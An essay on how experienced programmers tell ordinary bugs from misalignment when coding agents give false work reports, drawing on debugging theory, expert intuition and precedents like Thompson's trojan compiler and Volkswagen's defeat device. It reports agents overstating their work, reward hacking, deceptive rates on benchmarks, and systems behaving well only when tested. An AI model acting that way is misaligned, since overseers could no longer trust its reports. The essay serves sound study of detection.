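# How experienced programmers judge AI systems that act strategically

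## What programmers expect of code, and what a language model does instead

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in small pieces called tokens. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one of those tokens to the text, and repeats the process. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and change code over many steps with limited supervision. Programmers increasingly give these agents whole tasks, and the agent's final report is often the only account of the work that anyone reads.

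Sometimes that report is false, or the agent has done something its instructions ruled out. An engineer who notices has to judge why it happened. The behaviour may be an ordinary artifact, meaning it has a mundane cause such as a software bug, a changed setting or a task beyond the model's ability, or it may be misalignment, meaning the system is pursuing something its developers or users did not intend. Experienced programmers have long practice in explaining why software misbehaves, but mostly with software of a different kind. Little research has measured how well they make this judgement. Much more has measured whether they trust AI-written code to be correct. That is a separate question, because an engineer can check every line because she expects mistakes and still never consider that a false statement might serve a goal.

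### A mental model at work

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works, which they use to predict and explain what the system does. The picture may be wrong or incomplete. People can also run it in their heads, as a programmer does when she reads a function and works out what it would return for a given input. UC Irvine's *Mental models* separates functional models, which are good enough for everyday use, from structural models, which help when something breaks but are hard to acquire from use alone. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), a systematic review, found that researchers share a core understanding of the idea and that research on it had declined over the years.

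A programmer's structural model is especially useful in debugging. In *Scientific Debugging*, Andreas Zeller works through a small program that should sort the numbers a user types. Given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. Zeller first uses a debugger to confirm that the zero is in the program's memory and is not a printing error. He then supposes that the sorting routine corrupts the data. If so, the data should be correct when the routine starts, but the debugger shows that the routine already receives three numbers, 11, 14 and 0. Setting the count to two by hand produces the right output, so the wrong count causes the failure. The count comes from a variable that is always one larger than the number of arguments. Zeller subtracts one and recompiles, and the program works. Because the failing and working versions differ only in that expression, comparing them establishes the cause.

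Amy Ko's *Debugging* names the steps in this chain. A defect is a piece of code that may cause wrong behaviour, a fault is the bad program state that results, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that somebody sees. A programmer works backwards from the failure, first reproducing it, then shrinking the input to the smallest one that still triggers it, and finally locating and repairing the defect. Ko notes that a programmer who starts at the wrong output and systematically checks every line that contributed to it is guaranteed to find the defect.

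That guarantee rests on expectations that programmers seldom need to state. They expect the same input to give the same output, so they can reproduce a failure and study it. They expect to trace behaviour to a line that a person can read and change. They also expect a fault to have no purpose. The stray zero in Zeller's program would have appeared whether or not anyone was watching.

Ordinary software meets these expectations imperfectly. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Vivek Haldar points out that threads, caches and automatic memory management behave unpredictably, and that engineers have long built dependable products on them. He argues that programmers should treat language models the same way. His advice is sound for output that varies, because a test can reject a bad result whatever produced it. It helps less when an engineer wants to know why an agent gave a false account of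 its own work.

### The same prompt, different answers

Most engineers plan for variation. Fowler (2025) observes in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* that a structural engineer builds in tolerance for what she cannot measure, whereas software engineers have been unusual in working with deterministic machines. In another essay, quoted on the blog duncan.dev, Fowler recalls that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs, and he contrasts this with storing a prompt, which does not guarantee the same result each time. *I still care about the code*, an article on Fowler's site, makes the same distinction between language models and compilers.

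The obvious source of the variation is sampling. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one. The same prompt can still return different text at temperature 0, although *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper about measuring the reliability of generated code, describes the output at that setting as deterministic.

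In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

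The cause starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, and 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order varies because a server groups the requests of many users into a batch and processes them together. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the chip splits up its sums. Many engineers had blamed races inside the graphics chip, where whichever core finished first would set the order, but the company's engineers showed that rerunning one model's calculation on exactly the same batch gives exactly the same numbers. Where two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, and everything after that point builds on a different text. When the engineers substituted arithmetic routines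 that keep the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower: in a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of them.

Programmers' instinct that a cause existed was correct, but the cause lay in other users' traffic, which no user could have inspected. After reading the work, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he, like many others, had believed the explanation about race conditions.

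How much this matters depends on the model and the text. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature 0, gpt-4o-mini, now an old model, gave differing outputs about a quarter of the time, and the smaller llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical variation hardly affects tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1 and matters most between 0.2 and 0.8. A user may also be comparing two different models without knowing it, because providers may put a new version behind an old name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes.

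The differences compound in an agent. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a run as a loop in which the model produces text from the current state, the surrounding software turns that text into an action, the action brings back an observation, and the observation goes into the next state.

S → Y → A → O → next S

One changed token in Y can produce a different command in A, after which the two runs have different histories. This makes it harder to reproduce a failure, which is the first step of debugging. Suppose an agent falsely reports success, and the engineer runs the task again and gets an honest report. She has learned little, because the second run may have diverged from the first at a near-tie between tokens long before the tests. To repeat the run exactly, she would have to hold constant the model version, the random draws, the serving conditions, the assembled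 text and everything the tools returned.

### Where the lines of code run out

A coding agent does contain ordinary code. Willison's *How coding agents work* describes it as a model inside a harness, the conventional software that supplies the model's instructions, memory, tools and settings. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time, starting with a system prompt that the user does not see and that can run to hundreds of lines. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness extracts the request, executes it and adds the result to the next input. Any of these steps can fail because of a faulty line of code, which an experienced programmer is well placed to find.

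Hydari and Iqbal describe how a language model calculates the probability of a single token. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h. Every token i in its vocabulary has its own list, wᵢ, fixed during training. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get that token's score, then turns the scores into probabilities. The code that does this can be entirely correct while the resulting sentence is false. An engineer who follows Ko's backward search into the model arrives at billions of learned numbers that no programmer wrote or can read as instructions.

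Zeller wrote that a programmer who lacks an ordinary program's code can only observe particular runs, and has to work around defects instead of fixing them. Engineers who use a commercial model are always in that position. They may have an excellent structural mental model of the harness but only a functional one, learned from use, of the language model inside it. One risk is that they attribute too much of the system's behavior to the harness, because they understand it better.

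### Three stances on one false report

The expectation that faults have no purpose is harder to test than the other two. Training reinforces whatever kinds of output score well, so a model may produce a false report because similar reports scored well in training. Some behaviour is also strategic, meaning that it is best predicted by assuming the system selects actions for their effect on a goal, including their effect on people who might stop it. The definition does not require the system to be conscious.

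In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move, and described three strategies, which he called stances. These stances apply equally well to Fowler's complaint that language models report "all tests green", but he finds failures when he runs the tests himself.

An engineer taking the physical stance predicts from the actual state of the particular machine. The disk was full, so the test program died halfway and the failures never reached the output. Dennett thought this stance was impractical for computers except in simple breakdowns, such as an unplugged machine.

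Someone taking the design stance assumes that a system's parts work as designed and predicts its behavior from the design. If the engineer knows that the harness passes on only the last 200 lines of any command's output, she can predict a false report whenever the failures appear before those lines. The false report will appear on every such run, no matter who is reading.

A programmer who takes the intentional stance attributes information and a goal to the agent, then asks what it would sensibly do. Suppose she assumes it has the information that two tests failed and that this user rarely reruns them, and that its goal is to have the work accepted. She would then expect false reports when nobody will check and honest ones when the user is about to run the tests.

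Dennett treated the choice among these stances as practical. He assigned the intentional stance to the computer's opponent, the design stance to its redesigner and the physical stance to its repairman, and thought a person could switch between them freely. A person can refuse to take the intentional stance towards a chess computer "and accept its checkmates". Programmers work as redesigners and repairmen, so the opponent's role is unfamiliar to them. It becomes useful only if the agent's behaviour depends on who is watching.

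Dennett also described a weakness of this stance. When a prediction about a person fails, observers first adjust what they suppose the person knew or wanted, and only later doubt that the person is rational. An engineer convinced that an agent is hiding something can similarly reinterpret almost any log to fit that belief, for example by taking an honest report as a sign that the agent had worked out it was being watched.

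People also adopt the intentional stance very readily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that experts, too, are prone to intentional language about AI. They review an evolutionary explanation of the habit, which is that mistaking a bush for a predator is far less harmful than mistaking a predator for a bush. They accept that "as-if" talk of goals can describe what current systems do, but hold that any stronger claim about intention or understanding needs separate evidence.

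### Five explanations for the same sentence

Fowler's false report has at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | How an agent comes to report passing tests when tests fail |
|---|---|
| Harness fault | The harness cuts off the test output before the failures, so the model's input contains only passes. |
| Ambiguous instruction | The user meant the whole test suite. The agent ran the tests for the file it had changed, and those pass. |
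| Inability | The failures are in the model's input, but the model misreads them or loses track of them during a long task. |
| Reward hacking | Training gave credit for passing tests or for claims of success, and the agent produces the pass or the claim without the working code. |
| Deliberate concealment | The failures are in the model's input, and the false statement is best predicted by its effect on the user, who will now not look. |

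Only the last row fits what researchers call scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and only if nobody intended the goal.

In real cases, it is rarely clear whether an agent's misleading report was careless or strategic. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collects conversations in which a developer challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted the error. In one, the agent ran a code checker, filtered the output to keep only lines beginning with "Checked", and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error and showed that the "Checked" line can appear alongside error messages. An engineer could read this as careless filtering or as a way to avoid seeing a problem, and the record as described fits both. In another case, the agent's changes passed 225 tests, but it pushed them to the wrong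 repository and wrote "Done". A third agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung immediately.

Of the 339 false or unsupported claims that the researchers could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside genuine edits and passing tests. In a separate random sample of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The researchers compared each claim with the record and did not try to establish a motive, so this figure is a rate of misreporting and does not directly measure concealment. If anything, it makes a false report weaker evidence of concealment, because so many false reports have ordinary explanations. An agent's admission confirms that its claim was wrong but does not settle whether it was concealing anything, because the explanation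 it gives is more text from the same model.

A stricter standard takes into account what information the agent had. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the actual situation in pursuit of the agent's objectives. The benchmark gives the agent the relevant facts, then checks whether its statements or actions misrepresent them. For example, a tool might return an explicit message that a file does not exist, and the agent might then report having downloaded it. This rules out cases where the harness lost the evidence. It also makes inability a less likely explanation, though a model can still misread a message it received.

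Reward hacking is the hardest case to classify as either an artifact or misalignment. The term means satisfying the letter of a measured objective, such as a test suite, while defeating its purpose. It can arise from an ordinary flaw in scoring. Yang and colleagues point out that an evaluator that accepts claims of success rewards the claim instead of the work. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return, which began inserting assurances of success into its predictions. Its scores from an automated judge rose, but its accuracy did not. An engineer can reasonably call that a bug in the scoring, but the resulting system pursues something its developers did not intend, which is the definition of misalignment. Correcting the scoring afterwards does not undo what the model has already learned.

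Both descriptions are true of the same case, one of its history and the other of how the system now behaves. Neither settles whether the agent hid anything. It can write code that only returns the answers a test expects and say so in its report, or write the same code and report the problem as solved. Anyone who wants to score engineers' judgements has to decide beforehand whether reward hacking counts as an artifact or as misalignment, because an engineer who raises the alarm over it would be wrong under the first classification and right under the second, even with the same log and the same reasoning.

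### Misses, false alarms and what an engineer believed beforehand

A miss is mistaking misalignment for an ordinary artifact, and a false alarm is the reverse. An engineer can always reduce one by accepting more of the other, so suspicion and skill need to be measured separately.

If 10 of 100 agent logs involve concealment, an engineer who flags 80 logs at random will on average catch 8 of the 10 and also flag 72 of the 90 harmless ones. A colleague also catches 8 but flags only 9 harmless logs. A study that counted only the concealment they found would score them equally, even though only the colleague can tell concealment from harmless behavior.

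Yang and colleagues improved discrimination in automatic detection, though their target was unfaithful claims rather than misalignment. They gave an AI model the reports and the agents' records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. They then compared the results with those of a detector built on the same model and guided by their catalogue of typical errors. The simple request caught 59.71% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 4% of the faithful ones, while the guided detector caught 86.98% and wrongly flagged about 2%. A greater readiness to flag claims could not alone have produced both improvements. The detector still made mistakes. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a particular file because nothing in the record confirmed the file afterwards, although that command normally creates it.

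Good discrimination does not make two engineers agree, because each also starts with a belief about how common concealment is. Bayes' rule states how evidence should change such a belief. In the form that uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under concealment ÷ its probability otherwise)

Two engineers read a log in which the agent's report omits a failing test that was plainly in its input. For illustration, both assume that such an omission is five times as likely under concealment as under all the ordinary explanations together. One starts out thinking that concealment accounts for 1 case in 100, so the omission raises her odds from 1:99 to 5:99, which is 5 in 104, or about 5%. The other starts at 1 case in 10, so his odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, which is 5 in 14, or about 36%. She files a bug report, while he stops the agent and calls a colleague.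 Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. To reach his 36% from her starting point, she would need evidence 55 times as likely under concealment as under the ordinary explanations.

Published rates are consistent with both starting points. In *DecepEval*'s coding tasks without added pressure or temptation, the judge labelled 1.6% of GPT 5.6-Sol's runs deceptive and 22.2% of Claude Sonnet 5's. With an inducement added, the rates rose to 31.7% and 68.1%. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness, with 12 runs each, on small repositories that offered a shortcut resembling finished work. Most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and the two worst did so twice. Twelve clean runs offer limited reassurance, however, because a system that did this one time in five would still produce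 them about 7% of the time. These rates also come from tasks that researchers designed, and misreporting may be more or less common in an engineer's own repository.

Engineers can also dispute the factor of five, because it depends on their mental model of the system. An engineer who knows that the harness shortens old test output during long sessions will expect honest runs to omit failures fairly often, so she may think the omission is hardly more likely if the model is concealing something. Someone who has never looked inside the harness may see the omission as strong evidence of concealment. Research on expert intuition bears on whether years of practice improve such estimates, and a well-chosen follow-up test can replace some of them with measurements. Until somebody runs one, two competent engineers can read the same log and disagree about how common concealment is, how often honest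 runs look like this one, or both.

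## What theory and earlier cases predict about expert judgement

Many beginners believe that a computer understands what they mean. Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, described persistent mistakes that students made from primary school to college, whatever programming language they were learning. He sorted them into three classes, which he called parallelism, intentionality and egocentrism. He suggested that all three come from one "superbug", the default assumption that a hidden mind somewhere in the language can interpret what the programmer wants.

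A student might write a line that prints a warning if a total is over 100, followed by a loop that adds to the total. The computer checks the total only once, before the loop runs, so the warning doesn't appear when the total later passes 100. One student may expect the warning because he thinks the first line keeps checking while the loop runs (parallelism). Another may think the program can foresee that the total will pass 100 (intentionality). A third leaves out a step because what he wants seems obvious, assuming that the computer shares his knowledge (egocentrism). Students have to give up such beliefs to write programs that work.

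### Dijkstra's fines

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wanted programmers to give up anthropomorphic vocabulary as well. *The fruits of misunderstanding* (Dijkstra, 1983) called anthropomorphism the worst of computing's misleading analogies and objected to describing programs as "wanting" and "believing" things. *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (Dijkstra, 1988) suggested that university departments fine undergraduates a quarter and faculty members five dollars for such language. He also wanted to replace the word "bug" with "error", because "bug" suggests something that crept in while the programmer was not looking.

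One of his two arguments was that comparing a thing to a person brings in unintended human associations, most of which do not fit. In *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985), he recalled watching a film of a dividing amoeba with about a hundred other scientists, who all sighed with relief when the two halves broke apart.

The other argument was about wasted effort. A programmer who identifies with a running program imagines what it does step by step, one run at a time, and a program may have far more possible runs than anyone could follow. Dijkstra compared this to working out whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take enormous effort. But each domino covers one white and one black square, and the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other.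 This rules out every arrangement without the need to examine any of them individually. Dijkstra wanted programmers to reason about program text in the same way, covering every run at once.

Dijkstra's argument about effort applies poorly to language models. It assumes that someone can derive what all the runs will do from a text, but the code that runs a model is the same whether the resulting sentence is true or false. Engineers therefore have to study the behaviour that he told them to ignore. His argument about associations does apply well, because saying that an agent "lied" suggests guilt, a plan and a lasting character, none of which follows from one false sentence. His rule therefore helps prevent false alarms.

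The rule can also lead engineers to misjudge a model. A model's output depends on everything in its input, including how the user writes, what she asked for and whether she said she would check the result. It can produce text fitted to a particular reader, and in that limited sense it models its user. A novice who expects the computer to work out what he meant is now often right. An engineer who has learned to hear "it wanted me to stop looking" as a beginner's mistake may never consider concealment as an explanation. She would then think it so unlikely that finding a test failure omitted from the model's report would hardly change her estimate.

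Returning to the novice's belief would not help her much, because the hidden mind in Pea's superbug is cooperative. A person who expects the machine to understand and help is poorly prepared for a system that misreports its work.

It is also unclear how completely training removes the belief. Pea studied novices, so his work does not show whether the belief lasts through ten years of professional programming. Professionals did keep the vocabulary. Dijkstra walked out of a lecture when the speaker said "When this guy wants to talk to that guy" about two parts of a computer network. The essay *Don't anthropomorphize computers, they hate that* (2013) asks why programmers talk like this when the literature on learning to program suggests that they never would. They probably use it as shorthand. "The server thinks you're logged out" means that a stored value is wrong, and the speaker could point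 to the value. When an engineer says that an agent "wanted" the tests to pass, there may be no value to point to, and a listener cannot tell from the words alone whether she means it literally.

### When to trust an expert's hunch

Experienced engineers often recognise the source of a fault before they can explain how they know. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman collaborated for a long time on whether that kind of recognition deserves trust, a question on which they had expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire crew commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and, if it seemed to work, acted on it. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He remained sure that he could tell who would do well even after statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing. He called this confidence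 the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue calls up something the expert has stored in memory. It therefore needs an environment regular enough to supply valid cues, and a chance to learn them through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met these conditions, and could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Long-term political forecasting did not meet them, and highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that intuitive expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

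Random variation in a model's answers does not by itself violate the first condition. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment because good play reliably improves players' chances, even though they may lose any one hand. An engineer needs a stable relation between cue and cause. She might learn over some months that when one agent writes "all tests pass" without saying how many, it has not run them. If the provider then replaces the model without telling her, that wording may no longer indicate that the tests were skipped.

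How well work with agents meets the two conditions depends on what the engineer is trying to judge.

| Judgement | Are the cues stable? | Is feedback quick and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this code pass the tests? | Mostly, because the programming language and the tests change slowly | Yes, often within minutes |
| Is the agent's report true? | Partly, because typical errors recur but models and harnesses change | Only when somebody compares the report with the record |
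| Is a false report an artifact or concealment? | Uncertain, because the cues may differ between models and versions | Rarely, because a repair or a clean rerun usually ends the inquiry |

The last row matters most for recognising misalignment. An engineer who decides that a harness fault caused a false report will change the harness and stop investigating. If she was wrong, nobody tells her, so she counts the missed case as another correct diagnosis.

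Feedback can also mislead, as it does in what Kahneman and Klein, borrowing a term from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, call "wicked environments". Hogarth's best example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he infected them because he did not wash his hands in between. Questioning an AI agent about its motives carries a similar risk. If an engineer accuses it of hiding a failure and it apologises, she may take the apology as confirmation, even though her accusation helped produce it.

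Skill in one part of a job may not extend to another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Their example is auditors, who may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse with signs of fraud. Programmers are in a closely similar position, since they also look for deception in records they otherwise read well. But the evidence about auditors is thin, because it comes from a personal communication from another researcher.

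Experts' confidence does not show where their skill ends, because it often reflects how well the pieces of evidence agree, and several weak pieces that repeat the same information can agree perfectly. An agent's log, summary and later explanation may look like three independent sources to an engineer, even when one model wrote all the text in them.

Klein was optimistic because the experts he had studied, including engineers, usually declined to judge matters outside their competence. He considered noticing that a case is unfamiliar part of real expertise. But this protects an engineer only if she notices, and a false test report gives her little reason to think the case is unfamiliar, because it looks like thousands of other reports she has dealt with.

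When cues are weak, a fixed procedure may do better than a hunch. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgements with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. However, a formula needs stable conditions and a set of similar cases with reliable answers. Checks for unfaithful reports can meet the second requirement, because someone can compare a claim with the record, but cases with a known motive are much harder to collect.

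### The first explanation that works

Long practice can also make an expert rigid. Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, called this cognitive entrenchment, meaning that the mental structures a person uses to understand a field have become very stable. On this account, a senior programmer understands software more fully and accurately than a junior one but has more trouble changing that understanding.

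The best evidence comes from chess. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, gave players positions that had both a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution stopped even experts from finding the better one, and reduced their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. They also review an earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma that separates this effect from the difficulty of the positions. When a familiar solution was available, only 11% of the solutions players chose were the best one. A second group saw nearly the same positions, with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and 69% found the best one. Trinh (2019) reports in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* that players in Bilalić's experiments said they were searching for something better while their eyes kept returning to features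 of their first idea.

The familiar solution in these positions worked, so nothing prompted the player to doubt it. The explanation "it was a bug" can go unquestioned for the same reason. An engineer finds that the harness shortens long test output, raises the limit and gets an honest report on the next run. She would see this if the shortened output had caused the false report, but she might also see it if the agent reports honestly whenever its input shows that somebody is examining the test output. Because she now has a cause, a fix and a passing check, she will probably stop investigating.

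Two findings are evidence against the view that expertise simply makes people rigid. The stronger the chess players were, the less they fixated on the familiar solution. And when researchers changed the rules of bridge, experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes but still played better. Bilalić and colleagues object to using the bridge result at all, because changing the rules creates a new game in which the bridge experts are no longer experts.

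Their objection matters for agents. If diagnosing an agent is still ordinary debugging, the most skilled debuggers should be the least likely to stop at the first explanation, but if it is a new kind of task, their skill protects them much less. It is probably a mix, with ordinary debugging for the harness and a new kind of task for the model.

Dane argued, in Trinh's summary, that experts can avoid entrenchment by working in a changing environment within their field or by paying more attention to tasks outside it. Trinh reports that no study had tested either proposal by 2019. In her own study of a small sample of healthcare professionals, others saw those with more expertise as more flexible, provided those professionals rated themselves high in humility. None of this was about programmers, but it suggests that years of experience are a crude measure, and that an engineer who has handled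 break-ins or unreliable networks may differ from one who has spent the same years on predictable code.

### Components that send conflicting messages

Computing already has a theory of systems whose components may send false information. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease set it out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), which describes generals around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack, though some of them may be traitors. In a Byzantine fault, a component sends different information to different parts of a system.

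With ordinary messages, three generals cannot solve the problem if one is a traitor. If a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat", he cannot tell whether the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is misreporting, because he receives the same messages in both cases. Loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of the group, so at least four generals are needed to cope with one traitor and seven to cope with two. If all messages carry unforgeable signatures, three generals can cope with one traitor.

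A component can send conflicting messages without anyone intending to deceive. For example, a damaged circuit may hold a wire at a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, so that one receiver reads 0 and another reads 1. The engineer designs for the worst combination of messages and doesn't need to know why a component sent them. This is a sound way to build a system, and engineers can treat an agent's report similarly by requiring independent evidence before they act on it. But the method assumes a limit on how many components are faulty, and three copies of one model checking each other could all fail together. Because the method was designed to make diagnosis unnecessary, it also gives engineers no practice in it.

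### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, built a compiler that really was treacherous. A compiler translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how he changed a compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added a second one that inserted both changes whenever the compiler translated a compiler. He could then delete them from the source. After that, translating the clean source with the altered compiler produced another compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program.

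Thompson remarked that such a change would be a "bug" if it were accidental, but was a "Trojan horse" because it was deliberate. A reader who found his code would soon have known it was deliberate, since nobody writes a search for one particular line of the login program by accident. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, obtained the original code, which consists of 99 lines and a short script. Near the top, it checks whether somebody has asked the compiler to print its intermediate output and, if so, does nothing, to avoid discovery. A language model has no equivalent line for an engineer to find.

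Skilled programmers did come across the compromised compiler. Around 1975 another group at Bell Labs, known as PWB, copied it. Thompson had made a mistake that caused the compiler to grow each time it compiled itself, and the group noticed the growth. Thompson (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, an email to a Unix history list, recalled that they played with the compiler until they broke its ability to copy itself, and was not sure they ever realised what was going on. His former colleague McIlroy (2021), in the same discussion, credited them with finding the Trojan horse without looking for it. Both were recalling events from more than four decades earlier. If Thompson is right, the group removed the sabotage through ordinary debugging, perhaps without recognising it as sabotage.

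McIlroy also described a mistake of his own, made while he and Jim Reeds were building a high-security version of Unix. When they first switched on its integrity checks, the system reported a security violation during startup. They "were sure it was a bug", but the system had caught a virus copying itself. Their colleague Tom Duff had written the virus and thought he had eradicated it. One anecdote cannot show how often experts mistake a correct alarm for a bug, but it does show that even security experts working on a security system can do so.

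Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from code written by somebody untrustworthy. McIlroy answered that people can certainly discover such a Trojan horse if they look for it. The two views are compatible. In Cox's reconstruction, inspecting the clean source did not reveal the Trojan horse, but inspecting the compromised binary did, because it was 12,918 bytes long instead of 10,724.

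### Exploits that nobody wrote

Thompson wrote his deception himself, but evolutionary computing has produced similar behaviour that nobody wrote. Researchers generate many variants of a program, keep those that score best, alter them at random and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases in which the results surprised the researchers. In one, GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, had to fix a program that sorted numbers badly. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files of correct answers. One variant deleted the files, and because of how the test was written, it and all its competitors then received perfect scores.

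The researchers usually closed the loophole and carried on, and stories about the exploits spread mainly by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues write that people in the field often treated the exploits as obstacles rather than findings. A patch is the right response to a single loophole, but it becomes a mistake when the engineer assumes that the loophole was the whole problem.

In one experiment, Charles Ofria wanted to prevent digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. This worked at first, but then copying rates began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

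Ofria made the test inputs as random as those in the normal environment. Some tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms then evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. As a result, some of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

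An engineer could explain everything that happened from the design. Deletion removed the organisms that showed their speed and left those that did not, and no organism had any notion of a test. But someone who saw the constant inputs as an isolated bug would have expected random inputs to fix the problem. Someone who took the intentional stance would have asked how something trying to pass the test would respond, and would have expected the organisms to find another way around it.

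The collection can't be used to estimate how common such exploits are, because the editors chose the most striking of 90 submissions. It also includes some cases in which expert judgement was right. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake landing aircraft and got near-perfect results almost at once. He found them suspicious and traced them to a calculation that overflowed and recorded an enormous force as zero. An expert in seismic data rejected evolved maps of underground rock that had scored very well. Both recognised from experience that the result was wrong, but finding out why took further work.

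### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Volkswagen's diesel cars provide the best-documented case of software that behaved well only during tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads, and expected them to be clean. The results, published in May 2014, showed that on the road a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both met the standard on rollers in a California laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road as well. The engineers reported the discrepancy but did not allege cheating.

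Regulators at the California Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency asked Volkswagen to explain. According to the federal agency's notice of violation, the company spent about a year blaming technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. These explanations were plausible because cold, hills and hard acceleration raise emissions. In December 2014 the company recalled cars for a software update that it said would solve the problem.

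The California regulators tested an updated car in May 2015 and found that its road emissions were still too high. They then designed a laboratory test that repeatedly ran one part of the official driving cycle. Emissions rose as the test went on, although the exhaust system was warm enough to clean them. None of the company's technical explanations accounted for the results. The agencies made clear that they would not approve the 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation, and on 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a defeat device. The software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise an official test, and applied the full emission controls only during the test.

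The regulators' working explanation was at first a technical fault, and they took more than a year to abandon it. They did so by changing the conditions the software used to recognise a test, and by refusing to accept an explanation that did not fit the measurements. People who knew about the software could reason much faster. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 guilty plea, parts began to fail in some cars around 2012, and company engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road and wearing out the exhaust system. They responded by making the software better at recognising a test.

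People had written Volkswagen's strategy into code and could confess to it, so regulators had something definite to find and someone to pressure. A language model may act differently under test without anyone having intended it, and its developers could then deny in good faith that they built it to do so. Of the methods that exposed Volkswagen, comparing results in the test with results on the road carries over most directly to language models.

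### Four predictions

Together, the theory and the precedents suggest four things about how experienced programmers will judge agents, each of which evidence could contradict.

1. Experts will reach first for a bug. Their training, the pull of a familiar solution and McIlroy's story all point this way. Because most false reports do have ordinary causes, the habit will usually give the right answer, so a fair test must include cases of known misalignment. The prediction fails if experienced engineers raise concealment early and without prompting in those cases.

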